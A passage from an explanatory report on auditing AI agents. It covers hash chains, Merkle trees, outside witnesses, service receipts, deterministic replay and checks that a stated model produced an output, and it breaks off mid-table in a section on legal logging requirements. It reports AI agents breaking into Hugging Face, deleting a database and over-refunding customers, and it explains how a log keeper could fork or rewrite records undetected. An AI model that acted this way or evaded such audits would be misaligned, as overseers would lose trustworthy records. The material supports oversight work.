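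Flight recorders are a poor model for deciding what to record about an AI agent. Aircraft obey known physics, and decades of accidents have taught investigators that they will need altitude, airspeed and the positions of the controls. No such list exists for an agent that can write programs and send messages, because the action that matters might be one line of code among thousands, a changed password or an email to the wrong person. If engineers choose a few fields in advance, they may fail to record the cause of an incident.

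Engineers can partly avoid this problem by keeping all the text instead of a selection. Software can exactly copy the instructions and tool results that a text-only language model receives, whereas no recorder can capture everything a pilot saw and felt. But a complete copy of the text still leaves out what happened elsewhere. If an agent runs a program on another company's computer and gets back only the word "done", its log may contain nothing else about what the program did.

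## Detecting altered and missing entries

The company that keeps an AI system's log can usually change a line without leaving a trace. Cryptographers have found efficient ways to expose such changes, provided that someone outside the company holds a small piece of data. They have had much less success detecting events that nobody recorded.

### Write-once storage

One old safeguard is storage that accepts new data but won't erase or overwrite what it already holds. In 1997 the SEC began letting stockbrokers keep records electronically if they used such storage, which then usually meant optical discs. Cloud companies now offer it as a setting, so even a file's owner can't delete it before a chosen date.

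Write-once storage stops the owner from erasing an entry, but she still decides what to record. If she leaves an event out or describes it falsely, the storage will preserve her version. If the records are on discs, she can also write a second set with different contents, destroy the first and present the second as the original.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on all the entries before it. Let m(i) be entry number i, h(i) its hash and H the function that computes hashes. Then

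h(i) = H(h(i−1), m(i))

The software hashes each new entry together with the previous hash, starting from a fixed value, h(0). SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 32-byte hash whatever the length of the entry.

Suppose an agent's log has four entries. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones. The last column shows what a checker would compute if the company later changed "400" to "40" in entry 2.

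| i | Entry m(i) | Original h(i) | Recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the customer database | 3f | 3f |
| 2 | Deleted 400 records | a8 | 0d |
| 3 | Emailed a report to the manager | 51 | e2 |
| 4 | Stopped | c7 | 94 |

If the company changes only the wording, the checker gets 0d for entry 2 and sees that it doesn't match the a8 in the log. The company can replace a8 with 0d, but entry 3's original hash, 51, depended on a8, so it is now wrong. Correcting 51 to e2 makes c7 wrong. Once the company also replaces c7 with 94, all the hashes match again. An ordinary laptop could do this for a million short entries in seconds.

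Someone who has only the log then can't detect the change. But an auditor who wrote down c7 on the day the agent stopped can see that the log now ends in 94. The company can't keep its new wording and still end the log in c7, because nobody knows a feasible way to find different text with the same hash.

The company could also delete entries 3 and 4. The remaining log would be a valid chain ending in a8, and a checker with no outside information couldn't tell that it had ever been longer. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a system for screening genetic designs made with AI agents. To catch such deletions, the system lets a checker supply a last hash and an entry count that she has kept elsewhere. She would see from the hash that something is wrong, and from the count that two entries are missing.

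Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a hash chain on a simulated log of 10,000 agent actions. They edited entries at ten positions, and the chain exposed every edit except the one to the final entry, because no later hash depended on that entry. It also missed all ten forks, in which the keeper continues a log in two ways and can show each version to different people. Each version is a valid chain, so the researchers could detect a fork only by comparing it with hashes stored outside the log.

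### Merkle trees

To check entry 2 against c7, the auditor also has to work through every later entry. In a log of a million entries, that could be a lot of data, much of it private. A tree of hashes, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed in the 1970s, avoids this.

For a log of eight entries, the software hashes each entry, giving a1 to a8. It then hashes these in pairs: a1 and a2 give b1, a3 and a4 give b2, a5 and a6 give b3, and a7 and a8 give b4. Hashing b1 with b2 gives c1, and hashing b3 with b4 gives c2. Finally, hashing c1 with c2 gives a single hash at the top, called the root, which changes if any entry changes.

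Suppose the auditor holds the root and wants to know whether entry 3 is in the log. The company gives her the entry and the hashes a4, b1 and c2. She hashes the entry to get a3, combines a3 with a4 to get b2, combines b1 with b2 to get c1, and combines c1 with c2. If the result matches her root, the log contained exactly this entry when the company gave her the root. She can check this without seeing the other seven entries.

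She can also check that the company has only added to the log. Suppose she first wrote down the root when the log had six entries. The tree then had c1 on the left and only b3 on the right, so the root was the hash of c1 and b3. Now that the log has eight entries, the company gives her c1, b3 and b4. She combines c1 with b3 and compares the result with the old root. Then she combines b3 with b4 to get c2, combines c1 with c2, and compares the result with the new root. If the company had altered any of the first six entries, it couldn't have found three hashes that passed both checks.

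Each time the log doubles in length, the proof that it contains an entry grows by only one hash. Eight entries need three hashes, and a million need about 20, because doubling from one entry 20 times gives slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes about 640 bytes for a million entries and 960 for a billion. Adding entries also takes little computation, because completed parts of the tree, such as c1, stay what *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) calls "frozen" while the log grows.

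### From timestamps to audits

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, then at the telephone research company Bellcore, wanted to date digital documents as reliably as a bound notebook dates an experiment. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), they considered the risk of someone bribing a timestamping service to backdate a file. In one of their schemes, the service uses hashes to link each customer's certificate to earlier ones, so it would have to change certificates that other customers already hold to backdate a file. Surety, a company they founded, later published a hash every week in the New York Times, so outsiders could check that week's hash against an old copy of the newspaper.

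*Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs* (Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, 1997) describes a way to detect changes an intruder makes to earlier entries. A computer uses a secret key to compute a tag for each entry. At regular intervals, it replaces the key with a new one, derived from the old by a calculation that can't feasibly be reversed, and erases the old one. If the key changes daily, an intruder who breaks in on Thursday finds only Thursday's key. He can forge entries from then on, but he can't compute a valid tag for a changed entry from Wednesday. A checker who kept the first key can compute all the later ones and verify the tags. The method doesn't protect outsiders from the log's owner, who may have kept the first key too.

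In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assumed that the log's keeper might be dishonest. In their design, auditors repeatedly challenge the keeper to prove that particular entries are still in the log and that the log is consistent with what the auditors saw before. A kind of Merkle tree keeps these proofs short. In their presentation, Crosby and Wallach reported that the software could handle more than 1,750 new events or 8,000 audits a second.

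### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency applies these ideas to the certificates that browsers use to tell a real website from an impostor. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these certificates after checking that the applicant controls the site's name. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, and any authority can issue one for almost any site, so one careless authority can put everyone at risk. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates.

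Engineers at Google responded by designing public logs of certificates. Today an authority normally submits each new certificate to several logs, run by companies such as Google and Cloudflare. Each log returns a signed, timestamped promise to add the certificate. Many browsers reject a certificate that doesn't come with promises from at least two logs, so authorities have a strong reason to submit their certificates.

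Website owners, or monitoring services working for them, search the logs for certificates that the owners didn't request. Other monitors check that each log's entries match the roots it has signed. In 2021 they found a mismatch in one of DigiCert's logs, apparently because a single bit had flipped in a computer's memory. DigiCert stopped adding certificates to that log because nobody could make the entries match the root that had already been signed.

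A dishonest log operator could show browsers a version of the log that contains a false certificate and show the website's owner a version without it. But the operator regularly signs a statement of the log's size and root. If two people hold signed statements with the same size but different roots, they can prove that the operator cheated. If the sizes differ, they can ask the operator to prove that the longer log extends the shorter one, which is impossible if the two histories conflict.

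This works only if people compare the statements they receive. The system's designers wanted browsers and monitors to exchange them, a practice called gossip, but left the method for later (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, *NovaFabric*, 2026). Browsers never widely adopted general gossip, partly because reporting which certificates a browser has seen also reveals which sites its user visited. In 2016, Ewa Syta and colleagues proposed instead that several independent witnesses sign each root before anyone accepts it. If the witnesses also check that each root extends the previous one, an operator can maintain two versions of the log only by getting enough witnesses to cooperate.

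### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

The internet address 1.1.1.1 belongs to a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates for that address without permission, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Anyone who had such a certificate and its secret key, and who could intercept traffic to the service, could have impersonated it to devices that trusted Fina. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, while Apple's, Google's and Mozilla's did not.

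Fina had submitted the certificates to the public logs, and the earliest dated from about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. Fina revoked some within minutes, but one from May 2025 remained valid for more than three months. On September 1, 2025, somebody posted about the certificates on Hacker News, a technology forum. Cloudflare then received two reports through its programme for disclosing security flaws, and its staff mishandled both. The company began investigating on September 3, after Zhang (2025) told a public mailing list in *Incident Report* that three of the certificates were still valid. Other people on the list soon found more suspicious Fina certificates, including one for an address belonging to Oracle.

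Cloudflare runs public certificate logs and warns its customers about unexpected entries, but it had not properly monitored its own certificates. Its system didn't send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare also had too many certificates for staff to check by hand, and it had left alerts off for some of its domains because they were too noisy.

Fina said it had been testing its systems and had entered the wrong addresses by mistake. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates but couldn't be certain. It also couldn't confirm Fina's statement that the secret keys had never left Fina's control and no longer existed, because the logs don't record what happens to keys.

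The discovery also depended on luck. Browsers usually require certificates to be logged, but most software that connects to services like 1.1.1.1 does not. Fina could have kept these certificates out of the logs, and that software would still have accepted them.

### False entries and missing events

A matching hash shows that an entry hasn't changed since someone computed the hash. But the entry may have been false from the start, and other events may never have been logged. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric signs and timestamps records of agent runs, but he acknowledges that someone with the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

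In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a log alone can't show that it is complete. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent, and the agent's log lists two emails, both approved. The log, including its hashes and signatures, would be identical whether these were the only emails or the agent also sent a third without approval and left it out. Any check that uses only the log must give the same answer in both cases, but the company's claim is true in only one, so the only safe answer is that the log isn't enough to verify or refute the claim.

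A checker can learn more by comparing several records. In an example Zhao made up for teaching, a company's rules say that a person must approve each email with an attachment to an outside address. The agent keeps a log, a separate server records the approvals, and a mail gateway records every email that leaves the company. For one email, the agent's log shows that someone clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the server has no approval for it. If the server's records are complete, this email disproves the claim that a person properly approved every such email. For another email, the company has lost the server's records for that hour, so a checker can't tell whether anyone approved it.

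The gateway also recorded four emails from the agent's account, while the agent's log lists three and still passes every hash and signature check. The gateway's record doesn't show whether the agent sent the fourth email outside its normal route, the log lost the entry, or a person used the same account.

One unapproved email would disprove the company's claim. To support the claim, a checker needs evidence that would have revealed any unapproved email, such as a complete record from a gateway the agent can't bypass.

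### Witnesses, counts and receipts

An outside witness is the easiest remedy. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source program by Brian Kuan that keeps a hash chain of an agent's actions. A witness needs to store only the number of entries and the latest hash, so it learns almost nothing about what the agent did. But a company that acts as its own witness gives outsiders no extra assurance. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise concludes that outsiders must still trust the operator if it also runs the append-only log. BioFirewall's developers provide a way to send hashes to a second party but do not run such a service themselves.

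The longer a company waits before sending a hash to the witness, the more entries it can rewrite. If an agent takes one action a second and its software sends a hash every 100 actions, the company has up to 100 seconds to change an entry unnoticed. Sending hashes more often shortens this period, but costs more. A hash also can't restore lost data. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, investigators could retrieve only some of the logs, according to Kuan.

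Numbering events can reveal missing entries if each event gets its number before anyone can decide to leave it out. If a restaurant's till numbers each bill as it prints, throwing one away leaves a gap, but taking cash without printing a bill doesn't. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that runs on a separate machine, decides which tools an agent may use, and numbers every decision. The system can detect that someone later deleted decision 57, but it has no record of actions that bypassed it.

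The other party to an action can also keep a record, much as the payer kept half of the Exchequer's tally stick. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a scheme in which a service that an agent uses signs a receipt stating what kind of request it received, when, and whether the request succeeded. The receipt also contains hashes of the request and the reply. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. A company that runs the agent for the owner can't forge a receipt without the service's signing key.

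Figuera measured about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time to create a receipt and 0.28 to check one, on a laptop with a simulated public log. This suggests that the cryptography takes little computing time, but the test leaves out the delay of sending receipts to a real log. He also describes several weaknesses. An agent leaves no receipt if it acts without using a participating service, and a service could conspire with the company to issue false receipts. The operator of the public log could return ten receipts when it holds twenty, and all ten would pass every check.

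The biggest obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera says that none do. For now, companies would probably do better to use records that other systems already keep, such as those of a mail gateway or a bank. Zhao recommends sending an agent's important actions through a component that the agent doesn't control and regularly comparing that component's records with the agent's. This works well for a company checking its own agents, but a regulator checking the company would do better with the bank's records, because the company may own both systems.

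### What the 2026 proposals have measured

The strongest evidence for a second record comes from *Hearsay* (2026), which examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found that in all of them, only the harness that ran the agent wrote to the record. The researchers had five harnesses run 14 tasks, then asked AI models from three companies and a panel of people to examine the records. These readers could identify what had gone wrong in up to nine runs out of ten, but even the best of them noticed only about half of the changes the researchers had made to the records.

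The researchers also kept a separate log, outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model. According to Zhao, this outside log exposed all 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a hash chain that the harness kept on its own log flagged none. The chain's failure isn't surprising, since it protects whatever the harness writes, including false entries. The outside log's result depends on it recording all the relevant traffic, which is easier to arrange in an experiment than across a company's systems.

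NovaFabric's results show that a log can pass its security checks and still be incomplete. Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports that NovaFabric rejected all three kinds of tampering he tested: changing a field, removing the seal and altering the timestamp. But an early version recorded no network calls, file changes or human approvals in any real run, because of a programming error that produced no warning. He found the error only by comparing the records with a list of what each run should have contained. In a separate test, the server confirmed 41,774 uploads without writing any of them to its index.

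He fixed the early error, and NovaFabric then recorded every expected model call and every expected tool call made through a common standard. On average, its records contained about 65% of the types of evidence he had listed for each task. Some of the missing types were ones it had no means of recording yet, so the figure doesn't mean that it lost 35% of events. Few other proposals for agent logs report comparable figures, although such figures are more informative than a tampering test. A tampering test mainly checks for programming mistakes, because the mathematics already predicts that a correctly built chain will expose most edits.

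Time and expense are unlikely to be serious obstacles to using these methods. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder took a median of 48 microseconds per event with all its protections on, compared with 20 for plain logging. They estimated that storing hashes for 100,000 events on a cheap public blockchain would cost $2.30. The measurements come mostly from simulated agents, with only 38 events from real runs, and the price assumes particular fees. But even if both figures were ten times higher, they would be small compared with the time and money needed to run a large model. The researchers say they did not try to guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

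The evidence of demand for these logs is weaker. Kuan told Help Net Security that companies adopt logs like his because "it closes deals", but he also said that his users were mostly engineers and security researchers who were trying his out. He has a financial interest in demand because he plans to fund the work by running a witness service.

Someone also has to read the logs. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposes signed logs for AI tools that design biological sequences. It describes the technical parts as mature and identifies bigger obstacles: who would run the shared system, the uneven burden on researchers, and the limited number of people who can review the records and act on them. Cloudflare had a working public log and plenty of technical skill, but still took 18 months to notice certificates for one of its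 best-known addresses. A company that starts logging its agents should therefore decide who will compare the records, and how often, before it pays for stronger cryptography.

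## Re-running a computation from its record

Re-running works well for ordinary programs with careful records. But most published scientific code fails when outsiders try to run it, and a language model can answer the same question differently even with its randomness turned off.

### Starting state, program and inputs

A program's state is everything it holds in memory at a given moment. Let s(t) be the state at step t, x(t) whatever arrives from outside at that step, and f the rule that produces the next state. If f never changes, then

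s(t+1) = f(s(t), x(t))

A checker who has the starting state s(0), the program and all the inputs can compute s(1), then use it to compute s(2), and so on to the end. The record doesn't have to include any later states.

Suppose a program keeps an account that starts at £100, then receives a deposit of £20 and a withdrawal of £50. Anyone with those three numbers can work out that the balance went to £120 and then £70. If the program also adds interest at a rate it looks up online, the record must include the rate the program found, because the website may show a different one later.

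The record keeper therefore has to log everything that can vary as if it were an input, including clock readings, network replies and random numbers. The order in which threads, the parts of a program that run at the same time, read and write shared data also matters. Suppose two threads each read a counter that stands at 0, add one and write the result back. The counter ends at 2 if one thread finishes before the other starts, but at 1 if both read it before either writes to it.

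### The rr debugger

Programmers use this principle to track down faults that appear only occasionally. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, developed a free tool called rr that records a run of a Linux program and can replay it any number of times. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains how rr works.

A program normally reads files and receives network data through system calls, which are requests to the operating system. rr saves the result of each call. During a replay, it copies the saved results into memory at the points where the program originally received them, instead of opening the files or contacting the network again. Replaying a program that sent an email therefore doesn't send a second one.

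rr runs only one thread at a time and records when it switches between them. The replay has to switch at exactly the same points, and a clock isn't precise enough for that, so rr counts conditional branches, the places where a program takes one of two paths depending on some condition. The conditional branch counter was the only one on Intel's processors that reliably gave the same number each time.

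O'Callahan and colleagues ran five tests of rr on a laptop. Four of the programs took 1.49 to 1.79 times as long when recorded. The fifth test, which compiled a large piece of software, took 7.85 times as long, partly because compiling normally keeps several processor cores busy and rr runs only one thread at a time. The logs grew by 0.08 to 19 megabytes a second, not counting copies of the files the programs used.

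rr would be less useful for recording an AI agent. Its developers assumed that the program wouldn't deliberately interfere with the recording, which may be unsafe to assume of an agent that can write and run its own code. rr also stops programs from using the graphics processor (GPU) directly, and large language models normally run on GPUs. It could replay much of the ordinary software around an agent, but not the model itself.

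### How often published analyses run again

Many scientists publish their analyses as Jupyter notebooks, files that combine code, explanations and results. A reader should be able to run the code from top to bottom and get the same results that are saved in the file. Samuel and Mietchen (2023), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, wrote a program to test this on notebooks linked to biomedical papers.

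| Stage | Notebooks left |
|---|---|
| Found | 27,271 |
| Written in Python, with a list of the software they need | 15,817 |
| All the listed software could be installed | 10,388 |
| Ran to the end without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave the same results as the original | 879 |

Only about one in 18 of the notebooks Samuel and Mietchen tried to run gave the original results. But nearly three-quarters of those that ran to the end did, so the bigger problem was getting the code to run at all. In 6,588 cases the code stopped because a piece of software was missing or wouldn't load, despite the list of required software. Another 1,249 notebooks couldn't find a data file, either because the authors hadn't shared it or because the code looked for it in a folder on their own computer. A patient person could probably have fixed some of these notebooks, since Samuel and Mietchen's program made no repairs.

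Popular notebooks don't do much better. In *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?*, Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar (2025) tested 42,546 of them from the code-sharing site GitHub, and more than 81.5% failed to run without changes. The researchers judged only about a fifth to be beyond repair. One tutorial used a function that the notebook never defined, although the author's copy showed a valid result. The author had probably moved or deleted the function's code while the function was still in the computer's memory, so the run depended on a state that the notebook didn't record.

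To get more notebooks running, Nguyen and colleagues had a language model invent data to replace missing files. All 24 code cells in one notebook then ran. Running code on invented data can help a reader understand what the code does, but it can't show whether the original result was right, and the researchers didn't claim it could.

A better remedy is a container, which packages a program with the software it needs. In *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026) built containers for 443 notebooks from the earlier collection. The containers fixed the installation errors in 64 of 96 repositories, but only 59 notebooks ran without errors and only 15 matched the original in every cell. The code in 114 notebooks drew random numbers, read the clock or used something else that can change between runs.

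The researchers mostly took the first 100 repositories in their database instead of a random sample, so the percentages may not hold more widely. They also had to guess which software some repositories needed, because 79 of the 116 had no standard requirements file, and their guesses probably caused some of the failures. An author can avoid this guesswork by building the container when she does the analysis.

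People reproduce published results more often than automated tests do. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, April 2026) reports on a random sample of 600 papers from 62 journals. Data were available for only 24% of them. Of the 143 papers the team could test, 54% had results that could be reproduced precisely, and 74% had results that could be reproduced at least approximately. The share reproduced precisely rose to 77% when both data and code had been shared, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*.

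Some journals require authors to share both. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) tested 110 articles from leading journals with such a rule and reproduced more than 85% of the claims. The rule probably explains some of this success, but these journals also have other advantages, such as authors who are used to sharing code.

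Brodeur and colleagues also changed some of the authors' analytical choices, and 72% of the originally statistically significant results remained significant and pointed in the same direction. A re-run can show that a result follows from the data and the code, but not that the authors' choices were sensible or, as the fraud cases in medical journals showed, that the data were real.

### Why a language model can give two answers to one prompt

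A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token it could write next, and software then picks one, usually partly at random. When a setting called temperature is zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token. Even then, the same prompt often gives different answers on different runs, although the choice of token is no longer random.

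The trouble starts with rounding. Computers store most fractions and very large numbers in a format called floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits. This makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Writing 1e20 for a 1 followed by 20 zeros, a computer gives

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer adds 0.1 to a number so large that the tenth doesn't fit in the digits it keeps, so the tenth is lost. In the second, the two large numbers cancel before the computer adds 0.1. A language model adds up a huge number of values for each token. The differences in its sums are usually much smaller, but they can change which of two closely matched tokens gets the higher score.

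Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that many people were mostly wrong about why the order varied. They assumed it varied because a GPU does thousands of sums in parallel and some happen to finish before others. But the lab's researchers multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same answer every time.

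They found that the order depends on how busy the server is. A server saves time by processing several users' requests together in a batch, and its software chooses the fastest way to split up the arithmetic for a batch of that size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of software adding a, b, c and d. If the request is alone, two parts of the processor can share the work, giving (a + b) + (c + d). If there are three other requests, each part handles whole requests, and the order becomes ((a + b) + c) + d.

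The server's output is therefore a fixed function of its inputs, as the principle requires, but those inputs include other people's requests. A user can't see them, and a log of her own conversation won't include them.

To measure the effect, the Thinking Machines researchers gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Each token the model generates depends on the ones before it, so a single different token can change everything after it.

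This difference is harmless because both answers are true. But if an agent chooses between two commands with almost equal scores, a rounding difference could decide which one it runs.

### Exact repetition and its cost

Thinking Machines solved the problem by rewriting the parts of the software that add numbers so that they always add them in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the ordinary software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. The first version of the new software took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42.

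The slowdown can be much greater on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and the server's total output fell by 56%. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% with larger models.

Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, keeps the fast software and controls the batch size instead. It processes each prompt separately, then fills up the batch with dummy requests while it generates the answers, so the batch size never changes and the software always splits up the arithmetic in the same way. In one test, a single step took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary software, 88.4 with software that does the arithmetic in a fixed order, and 32.6 with CoRun. Some of the researchers work at Tencent, which runs large AI services, so they have practical experience of the problem but also a stake in their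 solution.

Repeatable modes can also fail. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. It checked whether the models' scores matched bit for bit when the batch and other details changed, such as whether the server read a prompt all at once or in pieces. With one small model, Llama 3.1-8B, three of the four set-ups tested gave identical scores every time. With another, Gemma 3-4B, all four had mismatches in every kind of test. In vLLM's repeatable mode, none of the 90 comparisons between different ways of dividing up the prompt matched.

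This is a strict test, because two sets of scores can differ slightly and still lead to the same words. But it shows that a mode that works for one company's model may not work for another's. Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and they used software to check a mathematical proof that it would always do so under stated assumptions. Vosti was faster than vLLM's repeatable mode at writing answers but slower than either program's ordinary mode.

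None of this helps with a run that already happened on an ordinary server. If a company turns on a repeatable mode afterwards, it will get the same answer every time, but that may not be the answer the customer received. Companies would therefore have to use this slower mode before they know which outputs someone will dispute. That could be worthwhile for decisions about benefits or medical treatment, but probably not for most chat.

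### What a re-run of an AI output needs

To repeat an output exactly, a checker needs the following.

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact weights, the numbers a model learned in training, at the original precision | The company may have updated the model or compressed it to save money |
| The same software versions and hardware | A different chip or program may add numbers in another order |
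| Every input token | Hidden instructions from the company or the scaffold may have shaped the answer |
| The sampling settings and the seed for the random numbers | The software may pick a different token from the same scores |
| The results of all tool calls | Web pages and files may have changed |
| The batch details, unless the server's results don't depend on them | Rounding may tip a close choice the other way |

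The record should hold the tokens as well as the text, because the same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way. Recording the seed is also not enough to guarantee the same output. In 2023 OpenAI began letting programmers set a seed and provided a code that changed when the company altered its servers, but it promised only to make its best effort to give the same output.

Storing the tokens is cheap. Software can represent each token as a number that takes up 4 bytes, so a long agent run of 2 million tokens needs

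2,000,000 × 4 bytes = 8,000,000 bytes, or 8 MB

which is about the size of a few photographs. This assumes that the log stores each token once. Agent software commonly sends the model the whole history again at every step, and a careless log might save all of it each time. For a run of 1,000 steps that each add 2,000 tokens, that would come to about a billion tokens, or 4 GB. A better log saves only what is new at each step. It also has to note anything the software removed from the history, since agents often shorten it to fit the model's limit.

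The weights take up far more space. A model with 235 billion weights at 2 bytes each needs 470 GB, and running it takes several expensive processors. A company can keep one copy for all its logs, but most outsiders would struggle to run the model even if they had the weights.

A checker re-running an agent should use the recorded tool results, as the debugger rr does with system calls, because calling the tools again could repeat actions such as deleting a customer's files. This works only while the model makes the same tool calls as in the original run. If the agent originally opened one file and now asks for another, the log has no result for that request, and the exact replay has to stop.

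### Checking an output without repeating it exactly

A checker who has the weights can avoid this problem by feeding the recorded input and output back through the model and looking at its scores at each position. The model follows the recorded text instead of writing its own, so one small difference doesn't make everything after it diverge. This is also much faster than generating the text again, because the model can process many recorded tokens at once.

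*DiFR* (2025) treats this as a statistical test. The company specifies the weights, their precision, the sampling settings and the seed. The checker then tests whether the differences between the recorded output and her own calculation are small enough to be rounding, or whether the company probably did something else, such as using a cheaper, compressed model. Knowing the seed helps a great deal because she can work out which token the software should have picked, although a server that follows the specification will occasionally pick another one when two tokens are nearly tied.

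Suppose, using invented figures, that an honest server disagrees with the checker on 2% of tokens and a compressed model on 7%. In 300 tokens, the checker would expect about 6 disagreements from the honest server and 21 from the compressed model. If she raises an alarm at 13 or more, she will wrongly accuse an honest server about 1% of the time and miss the compressed model about 2% of the time. With 1,200 tokens and a suitably higher threshold, both mistakes would be very rare, as long as the disagreements are fairly independent.

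In DiFR's experiments, the method distinguished models compressed to 4 bits per weight from the originals within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. This means that a sample from a compressed model would look more suspicious than one from an honest server more than 99.9% of the time. The AUC doesn't measure how many honest companies a regulator would accuse. Even with one false alarm per 10,000 outputs, checking a million honest outputs would produce about 100 false alarms.

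*TOPLOC* (2025) describes a method in which the company saves extra evidence while the model runs. The software stores, in compact form, the largest values in the model's hidden states (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output) and their positions. The checker recomputes these values and accepts the output if the differences stay below set limits. An ordinary hash wouldn't work, because even the smallest rounding difference would change it completely.

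The evidence takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about twice as much space as the tokens themselves. The TOPLOC paper reports no false alarms and no misses in tests with changed models, prompts and levels of precision. That is encouraging, but a method that makes no mistakes in 1,000 trials, for example, could still have a true error rate as high as 0.3%. A company that knows how much deviation the check allows might also look for changes small enough to pass.

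Both methods can show that a particular model probably produced a particular output. Outsiders usually can't get the weights of the leading commercial models, so they have to rely on someone who can. The outside investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for instance, had no access to the main model involved.

### Retired models

Outsiders can't re-run a computation once the company stops offering the model, and nobody can once the company deletes it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users of Codex, its model for writing code, three days' notice that it would shut the model down. About a hundred academic papers had used Codex, and nobody outside the company would have been able to repeat their experiments. After researchers complained, OpenAI kept Codex available to them through a research programme.

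In November 2025, Anthropic formally committed to keeping the weights of all the models it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, and to doing the same from then on for models in significant internal use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a looser promise in April 2025, when the company removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT. He said it would keep the weights on a special hard drive for historians.

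A later re-run requires the company to keep the weights, but neither promise gives a court or a customer the right to use them. The company would also have to keep the old server software and hardware that can run it, since a new set-up may round numbers differently. A checker could probably allow for some of that difference with a statistical test, if someone had measured how large it normally is.

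The developer of an open-weight model publishes it for download, so anyone can keep a copy, and a checker doesn't depend on the developer to preserve it. Organisations that expect to defend decisions years later have good reason to prefer such models, or to require by contract that the supplier keep a retired model available for checking.

### One output or a recurring behaviour

Suppose an agent deleted a company's database. If a checker repeats the run exactly, with the original seed and inputs, and the model writes the same command, she has good evidence that the log is genuine and that the agent produced the command. But even 1,000 repeats wouldn't show her whether the agent would usually delete the database, because each repeat is the same run.

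To find out whether an agent's deletion of a database was a freak accident, an investigator needs to run the agent many times from the same starting point with different seeds, in a copy of the system where it can't do any damage. If it deletes the database in 30 of 100 runs, the original deletion was not a freak accident. If it never does, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, because a behaviour that common would fail to appear in 100 runs about one time in 20. Detecting rarer behaviours takes far more runs. An agent that deletes a database once in 1,000 runs could do so 1,000 times a month at a company that runs it a million times a month, but a tester would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once.

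These tests need less information from the record than an exact repeat does. The checker is counting how often something happens, so she doesn't need the original seed, and small rounding differences don't matter much. She still needs the right model, the full instructions and a realistic copy of the tools and files.

She can also change one thing at a time. If the agent's instructions included the line "free up disk space whatever it takes", she can run the agent 100 times with that line and 100 times without it. If the agent deletes the database 30 times with the line and twice without it, the line is probably a large part of the cause.

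## What logs of AI systems contain and what the law requires

An investigator can remove a line from an agent's instructions and rerun the agent only if somebody kept the instructions. From December 2027, European law will require logs for some AI systems, but the companies that build those systems will decide most of what the logs contain.

### The log of one refund

Suppose an online furniture shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. A customer paid £240 for two chairs and one arrived broken, so the shop owes her £120, but the agent refunds the whole £240. Kirgis and colleagues mention agents that made similar mistakes in tests, refunding or charging customers more than double the correct amount.

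Kirgis and colleagues divide an agent log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts. Execution is the loop of model outputs, tool calls and results. The outputs are what the agent finally delivers and the grading of it. They had tests in mind, but the division also suits an agent at work. The shop's log for June 2 could look like this:

| No. | Part | Time | Entry | Question it helps answer |
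|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input | 10:02:00 | The model's exact version and settings | What happened |
| 2 | Input | 10:02:00 | The model company's standing instructions: protect personal data | On what information |
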